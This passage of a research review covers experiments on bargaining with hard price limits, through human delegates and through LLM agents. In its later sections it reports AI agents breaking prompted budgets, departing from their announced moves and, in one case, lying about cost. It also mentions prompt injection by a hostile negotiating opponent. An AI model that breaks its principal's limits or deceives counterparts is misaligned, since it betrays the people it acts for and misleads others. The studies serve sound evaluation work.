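However, some people left rather than accept offers that would have given them more than a third, apparently because they found the offers unfair. These exits wasted about as much money as the option to leave saved by preventing delay, and total losses did not differ significantly. Even where bluffing made no sense, 10–13% of opening demands were for more than two thirds. Heggedal and colleagues take this as an estimate of how many people are naturally obstinate.

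The result suggests that a few AI agents with real hard limits could have a wide effect if nobody can verify those limits, because other agents could copy the refusals without having any limit. But imitation may depend on people knowing how a hard bargainer behaves. In groups without programs, only about 11% of opening demands were for more than two thirds, even when nobody could leave.

### Why so few bargains failed

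Commitments on both sides did not produce the widespread deadlock that some theories predict, partly because deadlock was easier to avoid in the experiments than in the theories. The models in which both sides claim everything assume that commitments sometimes fail. The commitments that Chlaß and Miettinen tested always held, and a proposer could avoid any clash by not committing. Their preferred theoretical prediction for this game is that selfish players always reach a deal. They did not test what happens when both sides race to make commitments that can fail.

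Fairness norms also helped pairs agree. With 12 euros to divide, 6 each is an obvious split for two strangers. Even when Bolton and Karagözoğlu introduced a rival standard of fairness, only three of 86 pairs failed to agree. In the camera sale, however, only someone who knows both sides' values can work out the even split, so two AI agents that both aimed for a fair price could still set incompatible limits if each knew only its own principal's value.

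A known sum therefore matters in itself, and few ordinary sales have one. In *To Commit or not to Commit*, Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) had pairs negotiate over a shared project without knowing each other's costs. Pairs reached agreement 72% of the time if nobody had committed beforehand, but only 36% if the experimenters had already committed the proposer to contribute. In theory, a proposer who has already contributed has less to gain from a deal, so he is more willing to risk making a stingy offer. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when players could choose whether to contribute after failed talks, though it became significant again when they could also chat beforehand. The experiment shows that binding one side can prevent deals when costs are private, but it is only indirect evidence about price floors because the proposer was forced to commit to giving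 something.

A visible commitment also doesn't always persuade someone who is unsure of the stakes. *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining* (Guerra, Lavie and Turrini, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,041 people, in which some participants played buyers claiming compensation for a faulty phone from a computer program. The program had information on whether the fault was worth 50 points or 150, but the buyers didn't. When it was worth 50, the program offered 20, the amount a buyer would get from a trial after costs. Buyers accepted 13.9% of these offers. When the program also committed to paying a penalty if the case went to trial, they accepted 19.4%, compared with a theoretical prediction of 68%. Yet buyers facing a program that didn't have this option accepted about 92% of its offers of 120 for the more serious fault, which also left them no better off than a trial. Buyers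 probably rejected the low offers mainly because they were unsure how serious the fault was, rather than because they resented a one-sided deal.

People in experiments also get to practice, which an AI-mediated deal may not allow. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) studied 254 people dividing 100 points. One player named a demand, and the other could commit in advance not to look at it before naming his own. If the first player knew that he would look, she could demand nearly everything and leave him the rest, but if she knew that he wouldn't, an even split was the natural outcome. People learned not to look, but it took them many of the 15 rounds. When the first player couldn't see whether the other had committed, looking was the better option, and people were much quicker to learn it. In *The bargaining power of commitment*, which used a game similar to chicken, participants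 also missed the value of committing at first and learned it through repetition.

A firm whose agents make thousands of sales could learn in the same way, but someone selling one camera could not. Even the firm would learn less from each failure than the students in Jena, who saw the offer, both sides' commitments and the resulting payoffs after every round. A principal whose agent comes back without a deal may not know whether her floor was slightly too high or the buyer never wanted the camera.

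Finally, the computer in Jena showed each commitment to the other side and prevented anyone from withdrawing it. Two AI agents exchanging messages have no such system unless a marketplace provides one. Without it, they are more like Heggedal and colleagues' participants, who couldn't tell a real limit from a bluff. Those participants could keep talking for many rounds while the money slowly shrank, but agents with a limited number of rounds might use them all before either gave way.

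## Experiments in which people bargain through human delegates

Unlike the computers that enforced limits in these experiments, a human delegate may have a stake in the result and an opinion about it. The other side may also treat the delegate differently than it would treat the person who sent him.

### Price limits and deadlock

*Bargaining through Agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) reports the closest test of hard limits on delegates. It proposes that bargaining is extremely efficient face-to-face in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world because real-world bargainers usually act through agents.

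*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (Haruvy and Roth, 2022) describes an experiment in which the two sides had different information about values and costs. A principal spent two minutes alone with her agent discussing what she wanted, and set a price limit he could not cross, before he went into a room to bargain. About 15% of negotiations failed when a principal could instruct her agent only once, before the talks, compared with 6% when the two sides met in person.

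The principals' limits were the main cause of these failures. Whether agents earned a commission or a fixed fee made little difference, even though only a commission gave them a stake in the price. Principals compensated by setting tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee.

Distrust of a delegate can lead to a binding limit. A camera seller who thinks her agent won't try for a good price has to set the floor at the price she hopes for. She may then lose a buyer who would have paid slightly less.

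A slightly higher price would make up for the extra failures. Suppose the camera sells for 70 when the seller bargains in person, and 6% of her negotiations fail. She gains 28.2 on average. If 15% fail when she uses an agent, the agent would have to sell for about 73 for her to do equally well. The buyer's average gain would then fall from 28.2 to 22.8. These figures assume that the lost sales are worth as much as the others, but lost sales may be worth less when values are private.

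Principals with agents got a larger share of the surplus, and it was larger still when they could consult their agents four times. This is surprising, since a limit should be less effective if the principal can change it during the talks. But the principal may also have learned something about the other side's position from each consultation, which she could use to set a better limit.

It is hard to tell how much of the larger share came from the limits. Principals chose their own limits, and one who set a tight limit probably also told her agent to hold out for more. Schotter and colleagues did not record this private advice or estimate how a principal's share varied with her limit. Haruvy and Roth don't mention whether the other side could see the limit. If the other side couldn't see it, the limit gave them no reason to concede.

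### What delegates do with a limit

In Haruvy and Roth's own experiment, the proposer could tell his agent only one number. They recruited 320 people online to play an ultimatum game with 10 tokens, worth $2 in total. The agent made the offer on the proposer's behalf but earned nothing from it, whether or not the responder accepted. The number had a different meaning in each of four versions:

- It was the offer itself, and the agent had to pass it on.
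- It was the offer the proposer wished to make, and the agent could ignore it.
- It was a ceiling, the most the agent could offer.
- It was a floor, the least the agent could offer, which might suit a proposer who would feel guilty about giving less.

The ceiling is the closest to an ordinary hard limit because it restricts how much the delegate can give away. Each agent stated what he would offer for every number the proposer might choose.

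Comparing average offers with and without a ceiling would be misleading. Suppose five agents would offer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 tokens without a ceiling, an average of 5. With a ceiling of 5, they offer 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the average falls to 4.4, even though the agents are no less generous and the responders haven't changed. Statisticians call such data censored, because an offer of 5 under this ceiling shows only that the agent would have offered at least 5.

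A floor can cause a similar distortion by raising the average price of completed sales without changing anyone's behaviour. Haruvy and Roth handled censoring with a Tobit regression, which treats an offer at the limit as "this much or more" (or "this much or less" for a floor) and estimates what agents would have offered without the limit. The estimate depends on an assumption about how those intended offers are distributed.

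The estimates below come from Haruvy and Roth's regressions. Each entry has two figures because they ran every version with two slightly different screen layouts.

| Number the proposer gives | Agent's offer if it is a wish | Agent's intended offer if it is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0, 4.5 | 5.1, 3.8 (but he can offer at most 3) |
| 5 | 4.9, 5.1 | 5.5, 4.6 (but he can offer at most 5) |
| 8 | 6.1, 6.1 | 6.2, 5.6 |

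When a proposer stated a low wish, agents who were free to choose made offers closer to an even split. A ceiling prevented this, so a proposer who wanted to give away only 3 tokens did better by setting a ceiling than by stating a wish.

A loose ceiling could work against the proposer. A ceiling of 8 hardly restricted the agents, but they offered about as much as when the proposer wished to give away 8, and more than when the proposer wished to give away 5. Neither Nash's solution nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's accounts for delegates who treat the limit as a hint about what the principal wants. If the camera seller sets a floor of 50 only for protection, her agent may conclude that she would be happy with 55.

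Haruvy and Roth conclude that agents treat a limit much like a wish as long as it doesn't restrict them. The similarity is only rough, since their statistical test rejected the hypothesis that agents responded identically in the different versions of the experiment. With one of the screen layouts, agents obeyed the floor but otherwise showed no sign of responding to it.

Few proposers seem to have used the ceiling to drive a hard bargain. The offers they set themselves averaged 5.1 tokens, while their ceilings averaged 5.6 with one layout and 6.0 with the other. The average ceiling therefore let the agent offer more than the proposer would have.

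Responders didn't settle for less when they knew that the agent had a ceiling. The lowest offer they would accept averaged 2.7 tokens with one layout and 2.3 with the other, almost the same as when the agent just passed on the proposer's offer. But they didn't know what the ceiling was. They were also responding to a final offer, so the ceiling made no difference to their choice. The experiment shows how delegates interpret limits, but it doesn't test whether a visible limit can make the other side concede.

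### Delegates with no stake in the result

Haruvy and Roth's agents had nothing to gain from favouring the proposer, which may be why they moved towards an even split. In *Delegated Trust*, Fershtman (2007) studied agents paid a fixed fee in a different game, where one player could send up to 100 points to another and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. The second player, or an agent, then decided how much to send back.

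Players who decided for themselves returned 25% of the money on average. Agents with no particular allegiance returned 56%. When Fershtman told agents that they represented the second player, they still returned 35% or 42%, depending on how he arranged their fee. Agents who represented the first player returned 43% or 51%, but the difference between the two kinds of representative was not statistically significant. Each version had only 10 to 25 groups.

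These agents behaved more like arbitrators than representatives, and giving them a client's name did little to change that. The principals in Schotter and colleagues' study therefore had good reason to set tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee.

### Why proposers gain from using a delegate

A delegate can also improve his principal's share without a hard limit on what he can accept or offer. In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), players used delegates in an ultimatum game. The delegate's pay depended on the result, so he had an incentive contract rather than a hard limit. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share than those who made their own offers, whether delegation was required or optional.

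Commitment can't explain this gain. A proposer's offer in an ultimatum game is already final, so a responder who receives a poor offer has the same choice whether it comes from the proposer or from a delegate. Fershtman later suggested two other explanations. Responders may accept a poor offer more readily because the proposer didn't make it himself, or they may be reluctant to refuse it because refusing would also punish the delegate. In either case, the proposer gains by rewarding his delegate for making tough offers.

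The first explanation, known as blame-shifting, complicates research on limits, because a principal whose agent has a floor might get a better price thanks to the agent rather than the floor. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to compare agents who have a floor with agents who don't. Comparing agents who have a floor with principals who bargain in person changes both who bargains and whether there is a floor.

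*Lying about Delegation*, the experiment in which proposers could falsely claim to have delegated, offers some further evidence on blame. The 255 participants, in Dijon, France, bargained over 200 units, of which the responder was offered either 80 or 30. In a preliminary game with no delegate, responders accepted the offer of 30 in 54% of cases. In the main experiment, they accepted poor offers more readily when proposers could lie about delegating, and most readily when the delegate could refuse to be a scapegoat, as 20% of delegates did.

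Simple blame-shifting would not quite predict this. If responders were lenient because they believed someone else had made the decision, the possibility of a lie should have made them more suspicious. Perhaps being unsure whom to blame was enough to make them lenient.

Haruvy and Roth's results also count against simple blame-shifting. With each layout, responders demanded the same average minimum from agents who chose the offer freely as from agents who only passed it on. That minimum was 2.75 tokens with one layout and 2.2 with the other. If responders had cared mainly about who was to blame, they should have treated the two kinds of agent differently. Unlike the delegates in Dijon, Haruvy and Roth's agents earned nothing whether or not the offer was accepted, so responders had no reason to accept a poor offer for the agent's sake.

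This suggests that sympathy for the delegate may matter more than blame, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. If sympathy is the reason, a software delegate would presumably lose the advantage, because it has no fee to lose when its offer is refused.

### When a responder uses a delegate

A responder's delegate, unlike a proposer's, can be a commitment device. Fershtman writes that responders in the 2001 experiment gained a strategic advantage by using a delegate.

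In their published abstract, Fershtman and Gneezy report that hidden delegation instead reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. The advantage that Fershtman describes presumably belonged to responders whose delegates had visible contracts. In this experiment, delegates did not work as commitment devices for proposers, and they apparently worked for responders only if the proposer could see the delegate's contract.

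Katz's theory predicts that hidden contracts don't affect the bargaining outcome. Koçkesen and Ok argued that a proposer who meets a delegate should suspect a tough contract, but the proposers in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment expected a lenient one.

A seller whose agent has a secret hard limit could then get a lower offer and also lose the sale. Suppose the buyer of the camera expects the seller's agent to be more accommodating than the seller and lowers his final offer from 60 to 50. If the agent has a hidden floor of 55, the seller loses a sale that she would have made in person at 60.

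### Hiring tough or cooperative delegates

Proposers don't always gain from using delegates. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), principals could hire agents to make ultimatum offers for them. When principals had to use an agent, offers were significantly higher than those principals made themselves, which benefited the responders rather than the principals.

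Competition between agents had produced the opposite result in a 2010 experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber. They used a dictator game, in which the recipient must accept any amount he is given. As Haruvy and Roth describe it, agents earned a fixed fee each time a principal chose them, and principals could see how agents had behaved before. In the first five rounds, using agents made little difference to what recipients got. But principals increasingly chose the agents who gave away the least, and payments to recipients fell.

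Choy and colleagues conclude that the responder's power to refuse and the form of the agent's contract can change the effect of delegation. In a dictator game, a stingier agent always earns the principal more money. In an ultimatum game, the responder may refuse a stingy agent's offer and leave the principal with nothing, so principals have less reason to prefer such an agent. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, proposers could also set their delegates' rewards to encourage tough offers.

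Principals may use delegates to commit themselves to cooperation. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin proposed that clients who don't trust each other could do this by choosing lawyers with a reputation for cooperating. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997), an experiment by Croson and Mnookin, tested this idea under carefully specified rules for choosing agents. Consistent with the proposal, principals who chose cooperative agents could sustain more cooperation than they could alone.

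Hagmann and Feiler found in *The Agent-Selection Dilemma in Distributive Bargaining* that principals chose overly aggressive agents, so the agents who met to bargain held more polarised views than the pool of potential agents. Both sides would have done better with agents assigned at random. Hagmann and Feiler argue that choosing agents this way may be an important reason why bargaining through agents so often fails.

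Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a delegation race. To confirm a race, an experimenter would also need to show that each principal gained by choosing a tougher agent while the other side's choice stayed the same. Otherwise, the principals may have misjudged what kind of agent would serve them best. Also, an aggressive agent without a hard limit can still back down when the deal is about to collapse.

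### A race that owners avoided

Huck and colleagues tested for a race between competing firms by having 72 students in Berlin play the firms' owners and managers, with two firms in each market. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owners chose between two contracts for their managers. One rewarded profit alone, and the other added a bonus for sales. Everyone in the market saw both owners' choices before the managers decided how much to produce.

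The bonus is meant to make a manager produce more. If the rival's manager expects this, he should produce less to keep the price from falling too far, and the firm with the bonus gains at the rival's expense. But if both owners pay the bonus, their managers produce so much that both firms earn less than if neither had paid it. This delegation race is a prisoner's dilemma for the owners.

Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, which differed in whether firms kept the same rival and in how often managers chose their output. The theory predicts that owners will always choose the bonus in all three versions, but they chose it only 16% to 27% of the time. In one version, every owner chose the profit contract in each of the last five years.

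Their actual profits explain why. This table shows what an owner earned with each combination of contracts, based on figures from Huck and colleagues' working paper.

| Owner's contract | Rival's contract | Predicted profit | Average profit in the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Profit only | 400 | 416, 414, 358 |
| Sales bonus | Profit only | 450 | 293, 332, 343 |
| Profit only | Sales bonus | 260 | 272, 295, 259 |
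| Sales bonus | Sales bonus | 290 | 253, 265, 238 |

In theory, an owner whose rival uses the profit contract can raise her profit from 400 to 450 by paying the bonus. In practice, paying it lowered her profit in all three versions. She also earned more without the bonus when her rival paid it, although the last row of the table is based on only 13 cases. Owners therefore faced no dilemma and didn't need to be cooperative to avoid the bonus.

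The managers had removed the dilemma by not producing the amounts the theory predicted. A manager on the profit contract should have cut his output to 16 units when he faced a rival with a bonus, but on average he produced 21 to 23. The manager with the bonus should have produced 28 but produced only 24 to 26. Huck and colleagues interpret the profit-contract manager's extra output as punishment, which they attribute to a dislike of earning less than the other side.

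Ordinary cooperation between owners probably played some part, especially at the start. But people in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually cooperate less over time, while these owners avoided the bonus more often over time in two of the versions, with no significant change in the third. Huck and colleagues point out that their firms were identical, which made unequal results look unfair. They suggest that strategic contracts might work better between firms with different costs, where some inequality is unavoidable.

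The experiment is only a partial guide to bargaining under hard limits, because the managers with a sales bonus could still hold back, and did, which a delegate with a hard floor cannot do.

Managers could also punish a rival while losing little themselves. If one manager has a bonus and produces 28 units, the other can produce 20 units instead of 16, which reduces his own pay from 33 points to 31 and the rival owner's profit from 450 to 350. In the camera sale, a buyer who refuses to meet a floor of 85 gives up his entire gain of 15 to deprive the seller of 45. He can't punish her a little and still get the camera, so he may be more likely to give in, which would make setting a high floor more tempting.

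A wrong guess about the other side is also much more harmful when bargainers set hard limits. Two owners who both chose the bonus still earned about 250 points each, because firms that compete fiercely keep selling, whereas two bargainers with incompatible limits get nothing from each other.

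## Simulations in which AI agents bargain with each other under limits

The managers in Huck and colleagues' experiment could hold back even when their contracts rewarded aggression. An AI agent can also depart from its mandate. If a seller's agent abandons its price floor under pressure, the buyer has little reason to raise its offer to meet the floor.

### How often agents break a limit in the prompt

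In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. The buyer's agent had the retail price, its user's budget and a prompt instruction not to exceed that budget "under any circumstances". The seller's agent had the retail price, an estimate of the wholesale cost and a prompt instruction not to sell below that cost. Nine models each played both roles against every model, including themselves, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

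Each product appeared with five budgets: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, the midpoint between retail price and cost, the cost, and 80% of the cost. With the smallest budget, no sale could stay within both agents' limits.

These results are from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced all nine. The table gives broken limits as a percentage of all negotiations. No buyer broke either of the two largest budgets, so the third column covers only the three smaller ones.

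| Model | Broke its budget as buyer, all five budgets | Broke its budget as buyer, three smallest budgets | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 0.6% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.9% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 2.8% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 3.6% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 4.6% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 5.0% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 8.0% | 2.14% |
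| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 10.4% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 19.6% | 7.91% |

The third column is the better measure because a limit tests an agent only when obeying it would prevent a deal. Most sellers also broke their limit more often when the buyer had the smallest budget. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of those negotiations. Some of the violations may be errors by another model, GPT-4o, which determined from the messages whether the buyer had accepted and at what price.

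Newer models rarely break a limit of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, the test whose prompt contains "Hard Rules". Each model played 1,800 negotiations against a programmed opponent and had a worst price it was allowed to accept. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides, and the opponent never broke its own limit, so the model could make a deal only by breaking its limit. Twelve models never did, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once in 600 negotiations. Across all negotiations, seven models committed no serious violations, such as an offer beyond their own limit or an invalid move. The worst model committed one in 2.06% of negotiations.

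A limit is harder to keep if the agent has to work out what it is. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the supplier 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 40 units or 80. The prompt instructed both agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but didn't include a price to check offers against.

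The buyer's calculation is easy to get wrong. Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80. The buyer will sell only about 76 on average, because it can't sell more than 80 when demand is high and has units left over when demand is low. The order is therefore worth about 4,560 to the buyer, not 4,800, so a payment of 4,700 that looks profitable would lose money on average.

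Liang and Xu tested a baseline, a mid-tier and a flagship model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, one side lost money in 19.2% of the agreements between baseline models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models and none of those between flagships. A further 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies produced three loss-making contracts, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

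Nearly all the bad contracts came from the two models that don't reason step by step before answering. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that does reason. The two models that don't reason were also the oldest, so the improvement may come from general progress rather than from reasoning. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

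GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that how well an agent keeps to a limit depends a good deal on the limit's form. As a buyer, it almost never broke Zhu and colleagues' budgets or the price limits in TERMS-Bench, where it only had to compare two numbers. TERMS-Bench also has a commercial version, in which the agent has to work out its profit from the resale value, its costs and the size of the order. About a third of the deals GPT-4o-mini closed in that version lost money. A principal with a weak model would do better to calculate the limit herself and give the agent a number.

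These rates also matter for the theory of what happens when both sides set limits. In the camera example, with a seller's floor of 85 and a buyer's ceiling of 55, there was a delegation race only if limits failed more often than they held. If a limit holds 98% of the time, roughly the worst result in TERMS-Bench, the principals face a game of chicken unless they claim almost the entire surplus. But if both set incompatible limits, the sale fails 96% of the time. As models become more obedient, agents will save fewer deals by breaking their limits.

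These rates may understate how often agents would break their limits when negotiating with a hostile opponent. None of these studies tested an opponent that plants instructions in its messages to make the agent break its limit, one of the attacks Baracaldo describes.

### What a check outside the model adds

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, a seller and a buyer exchanged two, four or six messages about a price. The seller's cost and the buyer's value were both between 20 and 100, and a deal was always possible. A program outside the models checked every acceptance and blocked any that would lose the accepting agent money.

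Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer 13 times in 270 negotiations, and the program blocked all 13 attempts. In one case, the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer's agent and the seller asked for 55. The agent accepted, but in a private explanation it calculated that it would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should reject the offer. It reached the same conclusion in 11 of the 13 cases, including this one, and in the other two it mistook the loss for a profit. The answer format may have contributed, because the decision came before the explanation. Erdogan and colleagues also set all the models to low reasoning effort.

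The agent was told in its prompt to maximise its own payoff and that ending without a deal was worth zero, but it wasn't forbidden to make losing trades, so strictly speaking it didn't disobey a limit. The result still shows why enforcement is useful even for a capable model. A prompt can fail because the agent misunderstands the limit, miscalculates or gives an answer that contradicts its own reasoning, and a check on the final price catches all of these errors.

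However, the check can't find a better deal. In the example, the seller's cost was 35, so any price between 35 and 41.4 would have suited both sides. Blocking the buyer's acceptance saved the buyer 13.6, but the acceptance was the last of the four messages, so the sale failed and both agents got nothing. A system that returned the refusal to the agent in time for another offer might have saved the sale too.

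### Telling an agent to be patient

An agent's obedience to a limit doesn't show that the limit gets it a better price. Liang and Xu tested another part of the mandate, the principal's prompt telling her agent how patient to be, but they didn't test whether price limits do this.

The prompt gives the agent a discount factor, like the δ in Miettinen and Perea's model. With a factor of 0.9, an agent should value a contract 10% less for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.4, it should value the contract 60% less. In the main experiment, each agent knew both factors. As bargaining theory predicts, the more patient side got more, but the effect was much weaker than in theory:

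| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's share between copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |

The design explained only about 15% of the variation in shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of all the variation. When copies of a model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

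A principal can tell her agent to be more or less patient than she is, because the prompt doesn't change how much she loses from delay. Two agents can exchange ten messages in a minute, while a manager may take a week to approve the contract. Liang and Xu tested whether such instructions benefit the principal. They gave one agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, kept the other agent's at 0.9, and valued each result at the principal's true factor. The conditions varied by the agent's role (buyer or seller), demand (high or low) and which side opened. They ran 15 negotiations for each combination of model, conditions and patience.

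| Principal's true factor | Her role | Models that did best on average with her true factor | What suited the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 of 9 | – |
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 of 9 | Less patience |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 of 9 | More patience |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 of 9 | More patience for three, less for two |

Liang and Xu advise sellers who lose little from delay to prompt their agents with their true discount factor. But that factor, 0.9, was also the highest they tested, so their results are equally consistent with simply making a selling agent as patient as possible. No such rule holds for buyers, because the best factor depended on the model. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini earned its principal 234 more with a factor of 0.7 than with the true factor of 0.9, while GPT-5.2 did best with 0.9.

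The best setting probably varies because a patient agent holds out for better terms but also prolongs the talks. Raising the buyer's factor from 0.4 to 0.9 against a patient seller lengthened the talks from 2.6 to 3.4 rounds. Some models use the extra rounds to get better terms. GPT-5.2 held out longer than GPT-5-mini when it was the seller, and it earned 931 on average to GPT-5-mini's 680 when the two bargained with each other. Other models may just lose time. The order of play also matters. When the seller opened, buyers did best with a factor of 0.7, whether demand was high or low. Liang and Xu didn't isolate the cause of these differences.

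The possible gains are modest. If the principal's true factor is 0.9, choosing the best of the three settings for each model and situation would earn a buyer 75 more, and a seller 18 more, than using the true factor. The best possible contract is worth about 1,560 to the two sides together, averaged over high and low demand. The estimated gains are probably too high, because the best of three averages, each based on only 15 negotiations, will often be best partly by luck, and this measure of the gain can never be negative. However, a separate statistical test confirmed that prompted patience affects payoffs.

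Prompted patience is a soft instruction, not a hard limit, because it doesn't rule out any contract. An agent with a factor of 0.9 can still accept a poor offer in the first round. The prompt works more like an incentive contract, since it changes what the agent tries to achieve. The experiment therefore shows that a mandate can change how the surplus is divided, but it doesn't show that a hard limit can do the same.

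Liang and Xu also changed only one side's patience at a time, so they did not test what happens when both principals compete. If a simple prompt can make an agent patient and patience helps the seller, it might help the buyer too, and both could end up with slower talks and no better terms. This would be a delegation race with soft instructions.

### Announcements the other side can't check

Liang and Xu's agents had no reason to doubt the other side's patience, because both prompts stated it as fact. In a real negotiation, an agent would have to announce its patience or its price floor, and the announcement might be false.

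AI agents often don't do what they have announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six group games. They gave each model a public announcement of its next move, showed it the other players' announcements and then let it choose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average. In games with only two possible moves, they did so in more than 70% of the cases where it was profitable. These rates may not apply to a price floor that an agent announces, because the games didn't involve bargaining and the models hadn't written the announcements themselves, but a buyer would still be unwise to treat "I can't go below 80" as a fact.

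In one negotiation in Erdogan and colleagues' study, an agent lied about its limit and then turned down a profitable offer. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling GPT-5.1 an item that had cost Sonnet 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.1 offered 25, Sonnet replied that this was below its cost, although it had privately calculated a profit of 2.6. GPT-5.1 apparently believed the claim, since it wrote privately that the seller's cost was probably above 25, and it raised its offer to 26. Sonnet said this was also below its cost and rejected it, giving up a profit of 3.6. The bluff may have helped raise the offer, but Sonnet then acted as though its invented limit were real. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often bluffs work or prevent a deal.

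### Did small budgets win bigger discounts?

Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with smaller budgets got larger discounts. The highest and lowest average discounts from the retail price at any budget level were nearly 9 percentage points apart. Buyers with a generous budget tended to accept the first price within it, even though their prompt told them to get the lowest price possible. Haruvy and Roth's human agents had also treated a loose ceiling as a hint about how much they could give away.

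The seller's prompt didn't contain the buyer's budget, so the seller couldn't respond to it directly. The discounts therefore aren't clear evidence for Schelling's argument, in which the seller concedes because the buyer can't pay more.

Censoring could explain some or all of the difference, because a small budget rules out sales with small discounts. One product was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. With a budget at the midpoint, $24,295, every sale within the budget has a discount of at least 10%, even if no seller concedes anything extra.

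Whether this happened depends on how Zhu and colleagues treated negotiations that ended without a sale. They calculate the discount from the last price proposed, but they don't say whether their average across budgets includes those negotiations. If it does, the explanation above doesn't work, and the most likely alternative is the one they favour, that buyers with less money bargained harder. The limit would then have changed how the buyer's own agent behaved, not how the seller did.

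Some sellers learned the budget because many buyers revealed it, despite an instruction to keep it private unless they had to share it. Sellers who were told of a small budget may have conceded more, although they could not verify the figure. When the budget was large, sellers used it to raise the price, and some buyers paid more than the retail price after revealing that they could afford it. A budget meant only as protection can therefore lead to a higher price if the agent mentions it.

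Zhu and colleagues gave the buyer a budget but no separate value for the product, so their data don't show whether the better price under a small budget made up for the purchases that failed. This is another reason the discounts are weak evidence of commitment.

### When agents walk away and when they get stuck

Zhu and colleagues count a negotiation as deadlocked if it reaches 30 rounds without an agreement or an explicit rejection. Deadlocks were most common among weak buyer models with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. These buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. But in many of these negotiations, no sale could have suited both sides because the budget was only 80% of the cost. The agent's mistake was to keep talking instead of leaving.

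Recent models rarely fail to reach a deal when one is possible. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 12 closed at least 95% of the feasible deals. GPT-4o-mini closed only 52.2%, but it never broke its limit, so a principal who checked only for broken limits might wrongly judge it an ideal delegate.

Deals may be easier to close in TERMS-Bench than elsewhere, because the programmed opponent gradually concedes and walks away only if the current offer is worse for it than no deal. Even a simple program that gave up just 1% of its remaining room with each offer closed 92.2% of feasible deals. But it got only 27% of the surplus on average, while one that gave up 30% each time got 39%. This gap partly reflects the opponent's rules, which respond to how quickly the other side concedes, and the opponent had no information showing that the program would hardly move.

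Agents can also get stuck without any hard limit. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had one agent bargain for self-driving cars and another for human drivers over shares of a road. The agents had five rounds to make claims that added up to no more than the whole road, and later settlements counted for less. If they failed to settle, each group got a share in proportion to its numbers. Both agents used Gemma3-12B, a small open-weight model.

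Only 750 of the 1,080 negotiations (69.4%) ended in agreement. Agents agreed less often when both were told to be aggressive than when at least one was told to be fair, though the size of the difference varied. They also agreed less often when the two groups were equally large. This is surprising, because an even split is the obvious solution in that case, and the students in Jena had settled on half without difficulty.

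In every failed negotiation, an agent responded to pressure or criticism at least once by raising its claim. This happened in only 2.7% of the successful ones. Zhou and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove escalation caused the failures. A negotiation that ends in the first round leaves hardly any time to escalate, while a failed one lasts all five rounds. Failure also did relatively little harm to either side, since each still got a share of the road.

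Erdogan and colleagues provide better evidence on what happens when both sides bind themselves at once. In their auction game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price without seeing the others' prices. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Each bid therefore worked like a maximum price for the buyer, and each asking price like a minimum price for the seller.

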